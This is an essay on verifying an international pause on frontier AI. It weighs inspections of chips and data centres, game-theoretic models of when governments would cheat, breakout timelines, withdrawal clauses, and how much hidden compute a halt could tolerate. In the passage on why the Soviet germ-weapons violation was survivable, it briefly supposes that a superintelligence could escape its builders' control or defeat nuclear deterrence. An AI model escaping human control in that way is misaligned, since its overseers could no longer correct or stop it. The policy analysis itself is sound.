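These estimates mean a halt agreed soon would have to begin with inspectors, cameras and power switches. The more sophisticated tools would mainly let countries use more of their chips during the halt, and would reveal less to foreign inspectors. A halt could therefore start in less than five years, but a government that refused to let foreigners into its data centres might have to wait that long. None of the estimates covers a reliable way to find small hidden clusters, and Koopmanschap and Barten say it is an open question whether such a method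 is possible.

### Hardware and research as separate problems

AI hardware has more in common with nuclear technology than with germ weapons, and a data centre is probably closest to a nuclear power station rather than a missile silo. Both are large, legal facilities that depend on scarce materials, and inspectors have to go inside to find out whether anyone is misusing them. Most countries already accept such inspections of their nuclear plants. Data centres are more sensitive, though, because they hold the secrets of many companies and government agencies, and the theories of verification discussed earlier suggest that this would make governments more reluctant to admit inspectors.

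The comparison with nuclear technology gets weaker as clusters get smaller. Satellites can usually find a data centre with 10,000 chips. To find one with 1,000, inspectors would depend on sales records and informants. A cluster of 100 would be about as hard to find as a germ laboratory, except that its chips would have come from a factory that kept records.

AI research resembles germ weapons work much more than AI hardware does. A few skilled people can do it in an ordinary building, similar work is legal, and a visitor may learn little without reading files that the owner has good reason to protect. In one respect it may be even harder to check than biology, because a germ laboratory has to handle physical material that can leak, as anthrax did at Sverdlovsk. But a new algorithm does nothing until someone runs it on chips, so hardware controls could limit the damage from illegal research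 that inspectors had missed. Each year of such research, however, could reduce the number of chips needed and make those controls harder to enforce.

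## How much cheating an AI halt could survive

Secret research and small clusters of chips are hard to find, so governments that agree to a halt should expect to miss some cheating. The Soviet Union cheated on the Biological Weapons Convention for about twenty years, but this did little harm to the countries that complied. An AI halt might survive less cheating, because one secret project could be enough to defeat it.

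### Why the Soviet violation was survivable

The Soviet Union never used its germ weapons, and American nuclear forces gave it a strong reason not to. A weapon in storage does nothing until someone orders its use, so deterrence protected the United States from a programme it knew little about. The worst known accident, at Sverdlovsk, stayed local because people rarely catch anthrax from one another.

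Similarly, the world could probably survive a secret AI project that fell well short of superintelligence. Its owner might gain better cyber weapons or faster research, but the other side would still have its missiles.

A finished superintelligence could remove both protections. If its builders lost control of it, the danger would no longer depend on a leader's order, and threatening that leader would achieve nothing. If they kept control, they might be able to defeat deterrence. Rendall and colleagues cite analysts who worry that advanced AI could find and destroy an enemy's submarines and mobile missiles, or build an impenetrable missile defence. They also cite the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome the countermeasures.

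The Soviet programme was also slow, so discovering it eventually was enough. Under an AI halt, the other side would have to discover a secret project before it finished.

### When cheating pays

A simple model can illustrate what might tempt a government to cheat. The numbers are invented, and the model assumes for now that the rival is complying. Compliance is worth 0. A government that cheats has a chance p of getting caught in time, in which case it pays a penalty C. If it isn't caught, it has a chance q of losing control of what it builds, which costs it D. Otherwise it wins a prize worth V. Cheating pays when:

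(1 − p) × [(1 − q) × V − q × D] > p × C

Suppose the penalty is as large as the prize and the disaster is ten times as large. A government that can't be caught will then cheat if it thinks the chance of losing control is below one in eleven (about 9 percent). Above that, it will comply even without monitoring.

| Chance of losing control (q) | Chance of getting caught needed to deter cheating (p) |
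|---|---|
| 1 percent | 47 percent |
| 5 percent | 31 percent |
| 8 percent | 11 percent |
| 20 percent | None |

The result depends heavily on the penalty for getting caught. If the penalty were a tenth as large, a government that put q at 5 percent would comply only if it had at least an 82 percent chance of getting caught. A low penalty is plausible, since Moscow suffered very little when the West discovered its germ programme. Governments may also disagree about how bad the disaster would be. A government that thought the disaster only twice as bad as the prize is good would cheat, if unwatched, if it put q below a third.

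Expert opinion doesn't settle which side of the line governments would be on. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reports that median forecasts of human extinction from AI are often around 5 percent. Its model uses 15 percent because it also counts catastrophes such as a permanent loss of human control. In the simple model, a government would need watching if it accepted the 5 percent figure but not if it accepted 15 percent. These figures also draw on surveys of researchers, whereas political leaders would make the decision and may never have thought about the question in these terms.

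### Knowing what the other side believes

Advocates of a halt hope that a shared danger will reduce the need for inspectors. In the model, it can eliminate that need, but only if both governments believe in the danger and each knows that the other does.

Suppose Washington and Beijing both put the chance of losing control at 20 percent, high enough that neither wants to cheat. If Washington thinks Beijing's estimate is only 5 percent, it will expect Beijing to cheat and may start a secret project of its own as insurance. If Beijing notices, it will conclude that Washington isn't very worried about losing control. The two governments can then end up in a race because each misjudged the other, even though both would have complied.

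Roussel and colleagues call a similar situation "Trust". Both countries prefer a mutual pause to a race, but each fears pausing while the other carries on. In "Subversion", a less hopeful case in their model, the leader pauses because it expects to win anyway and fears a disaster, while the country behind sees a chance to overtake it. They think the conditions for a stable moratorium are limited now but improving as more people come to see uncontrolled AI as dangerous.

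It isn't obvious how a government could prove what it believes. A speech about the dangers of superintelligence would prove little, because a government planning to cheat would have every reason to give one. A government would be more convincing if it stopped its own companies before the other side had agreed to anything. But it would then run the risk that the other side carries on, which a treaty is supposed to remove. Nixon's decision to give up germ weapons first didn't stop the Soviet programme.

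Rivals who don't trust each other can sometimes keep an agreement because they expect to deal with each other again and can punish cheating later. Dasdan points out that the standard proof of this requires each side to see what the others do. The proof also requires their dealings to continue indefinitely, and a country that won a decisive advantage might not have to deal with its rivals again.

The model's most comforting result, that a frightened government needs no monitoring, has another weakness. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a paper on monitoring built into AI chips, has a similar model with a similar problem. The paper calls it unrealistic to assume that a high chance of doom would always deter a cheat, because one that was almost sure to win could give up some of its advantage to make the project safer. A cheat doesn't have to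 hurry if everyone else has stopped. A government that put q at 20 percent in a race might think it could cut that to 5 percent by working alone and carefully, and then cheating would be worthwhile. Working slowly would at least give inspectors and informants more time to find the project.

### When each suspects the other

So far the rival has been honest. If it may already be cheating, restraint is worth less, since the disaster could come anyway.

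Let s be the chance that the rival is secretly building superintelligence. Assume that losing to the rival costs as much as winning gains, that two cheats are equally likely to finish first, and that a second project doesn't make disaster any more likely. With the earlier values, a government that can't be caught will cheat when:

1 − q > 10 × q × (1 − s)

A government that puts q at 20 percent would comply if it trusted its rival, but would cheat once it thought the rival was more than 60 percent likely to be cheating. That threshold falls to 43 percent if q is 15 percent, and to 10 percent if q is 10 percent. A country that was only just worried enough to comply would therefore start cheating at the first plausible rumour that its rival was cheating.

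This depends heavily on assuming that a second project adds no danger, which is reasonable if the first superintelligence would decide the outcome before anyone finished another. If both projects would finish, and each brought a separate chance of disaster, joining in would make disaster much more likely. A government that put q above 10 percent would then stay out even if it were certain its rival was cheating. Fear of losing control therefore protects a halt most when leaders see each new project as an additional danger, and least when they think somebody is bound to build superintelligence and it might as well be them.

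Even a mistaken suspicion that the other side is cheating can give a government a reason to cheat. Soviet weapons scientists heard for years that the Americans were cheating, and had no way to check. Dodge and Hochberg already assume that China would cheat on an AI treaty. Inspections would therefore be useful even between two honest governments, because each clean report would give the other government less reason to start its own project.

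### How much warning there would be

Getting caught deters a cheat only if the other side still has time to respond. Arms control specialists call a rapid move from apparent compliance to the forbidden capability a breakout. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, calculates how long a breakout might take if a leading country and a follower six months behind agreed to pause AI development, but the follower secretly continued.

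If the follower broke out at the start of the pause, it would need 12 months to catch up, twice the original gap. At first, about 81 percent of its progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader, but these run out as it draws level. Both countries keep adding chips during the pause, with computing power doubling every six months, so a later breakout goes faster. The follower could catch up in 8.6 months after one year of compliance, and in 5.7 months after two. A warning that took ten months to arrive would therefore be in time for a breakout at the start of the pause but too late for one a year later, even though the visible gap hadn't changed.

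In Gan's main example, a 32 percent chance of detection is enough to deter the follower. The simple model's figure of 31 percent is close only by coincidence, since both rest on invented payoffs. But a follower that cheated anyway at that level of monitoring would succeed 68 percent of the time. That risk might be acceptable for germ weapons, where a successful cheat still faced nuclear retaliation. If one success could be fatal, governments would want to catch nearly every attempt, and monitoring would cost far more.

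As the time to respond shrinks, the countries must pay for more monitoring to deter cheating. In the example, after about 19 months the monitoring costs more than the pause is worth to them. If monitoring cost half as much, the pause would remain worthwhile for almost 32 months, and if it cost twice as much, neither country would agree to a pause. These figures are not forecasts, and they are less reliable than the finding that the time to respond shrinks because computing power grows. A halt that also froze the supply of chips would largely prevent that shrinkage, although better algorithms could have the same effect as more chips.

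Rivals of equal strength would have less warning still. A follower that was six months behind but had as much computing power as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months. If the two were exactly level, any secret progress would put the cheat ahead at once, so a pause could work only if a decisive advantage required a lead of about seven months or more. Roussel and colleagues also find that the temptation to race is greatest when countries are almost level. This is a problem for anyone who accepts McGuire's rule about parity, because a ceiling that China could catch up to might persuade it to sign but would also leave the United States less time to react if China cheated.

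The side that discovers cheating must also be willing to respond, and the obvious response is to resume its own development. Gan tests this with risks from a more alarming scenario, in which a race has an 80 percent chance of ending in catastrophe. The leader would then rather keep waiting than race, so its threat to restart isn't believable and no amount of monitoring deters the follower. The threat becomes believable only after about six months of safety research have made a race less deadly. Fear of superintelligence makes a government less likely to cheat, but can also make it less willing to punish cheating by racing. Such a government would need some other penalty, such as cutting off chips or trade.

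Not every breakout would be decisive, however. Gan assumes that a country loses something important as soon as its rival overtakes it. In the same example, a leader that did not detect the cheating and paused for the full three years would fall behind, then restart and still be first to build AI that surpasses human experts in every field. If all that mattered was who built that AI first, the halt could survive that much cheating.

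### Leaving openly

A government that wants to resume development can also withdraw from the agreement. Most of the security treaties that Finke (2026) surveys in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* have a withdrawal clause like the BWC's, though the notice period varies.

| Agreement | Notice required | Withdrawals |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | 2 years | Japan, which gave notice in 1934 |
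| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | 3 months | North Korea in 2003, which many members don't recognise |
| ABM Treaty, 1972 | 6 months | United States in 2002 |
| BWC, 1972 | 3 months | None |
| START, 1991 | 6 months | None |
| New START, 2010 | 3 months | None, though Russia suspended its participation |

(Finke gives six months for the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but its Article X says three.)

No country has ever used the BWC's exit clause. The Soviet Union didn't need to, because it could break the treaty in secret and still benefit from everyone else's compliance. Leaving appeals mainly to a government that expects to be caught if it cheats. This is consistent with Moscow's decision to end the nuclear testing pause openly in 1961.

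Finke recommends that an AI agreement require four months' notice of withdrawal. He imagines a country outside the agreement that suddenly acquires enough chips to match the leading members and starts building a data centre for them. The fastest construction of a frontier AI data centre took about four months, so members that gave notice when construction began could be free to respond by the time it finished. If there were no such outsider, he would leave out the withdrawal clause.

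Four months' notice would do less to protect members from each other. A country leaving the agreement would already have its chips and data centres, so its rival would not gain the time needed to build them. The notice would also help the United States more than China while American models remained ahead, by about seven months on Finke's estimate. Each country would have four months to prepare for the other's exit, but the United States would also have its lead. Once a halt had let China catch up to the ceiling, the notice period might be the only protection either side had.

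Even that protection would depend on inspectors staying until the last day. Without them, a government could start training as soon as it gave notice, or give notice only when training was nearly done. A fixed end date has a similar flaw. Finke proposes that the agreement run for five years, with a possible two-year extension, while a new organisation works out when it would be safe to relax the limits. He acknowledges that companies would use the remaining time to prepare if they expected the term to end without renewal.

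### What a leaky halt would buy

Supporters of a halt can reply that it could help even if some governments cheated. A government with a few hidden chips would make much slower progress than it would in an open race, and researchers could use the extra time to learn how to control more capable systems.

The most developed version of this argument is Plan A, a scenario in which the United States and China put almost all AI chips under joint inspection. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a blog post whose writer worked on the scenario, reports an estimate that the two countries could trace 98.5 percent of existing chips. If China hid the other 1.5 percent and used them as dangerously as it could, it would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind Plan A, puts a secret project's chance of success below 10 percent and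 concludes that cheating wouldn't be worthwhile.

A rough calculation gives a similar answer if, as Gan assumes, research speed rises with the square root of computing power. A project with 1.5 percent of a leading developer's chips would work at about 12 percent of the leader's speed, and would need about 12 years to do what the leader could do in 18 months. With 10 percent of the chips, it would need less than five years. The argument for a halt despite some cheating is therefore fairly strong if the hidden share of chips is tiny, but it weakens quickly as that share grows.

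The share might not be tiny if a halt began soon. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100 chips into China by the end of 2025. Its middle estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's AI computing power. Inspectors might find many of these chips, but Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out a hidden site with tens of thousands. But Plan A would start late in the decade, when chips smuggled by 2025 should make up a much smaller part of the total.

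One reader of the group's blog objected that China might gain from a secret project even if it failed, because the agreement would have slowed the United States down. But China would get that benefit by complying too. Cheating would put the benefit at risk, since the United States would probably resume development if it discovered the project. The objection is stronger if China thinks the United States would hesitate to respond, as it did over the Soviet germ programme.

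The long delay also depends on hidden chips not becoming much more useful. If the computation needed to train a given model kept falling by two-thirds a year, after two years a secret cluster could do the work of one nine times its size. Astral Codex Ten accepts that such agreements become impossible once people can train dangerous AI on the sort of hardware a university owns, which it expects within a few decades. Scher and colleagues think a halt may have to last decades, so hidden chips that were harmless at first could become fatal before the halt ended.

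The time gained by a halt is valuable only if both countries can use what researchers learn. Gan estimates, again with illustrative numbers, that a two-year mutual pause with continued safety research would cut the risk of catastrophe to 7 percent, compared with 80 percent in a full-speed race. That estimate assumes the first country to finish safely can end the danger from the other's project. If the follower instead finishes its project using its own weaker safety research, the risk after the same pause is 79 percent. Governments would therefore have good reason to share safety research during a halt, even with a rival they suspected of cheating, as long as the research didn't help the rival build more capable AI.

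A leaky halt could even leave things worse than before if it collapsed suddenly. Astral Codex Ten considers collapse the biggest risk of moving too slowly, and points to the end of New START and the short life of the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. If both countries kept building data centres during the halt, they would resume the race with far more computing power than they had when they stopped, and have less time to notice that something was going wrong. Such a halt would be safer than none only if enough safety research were done during it to make up for the extra speed, or if it limited the number of chips as well as their use.
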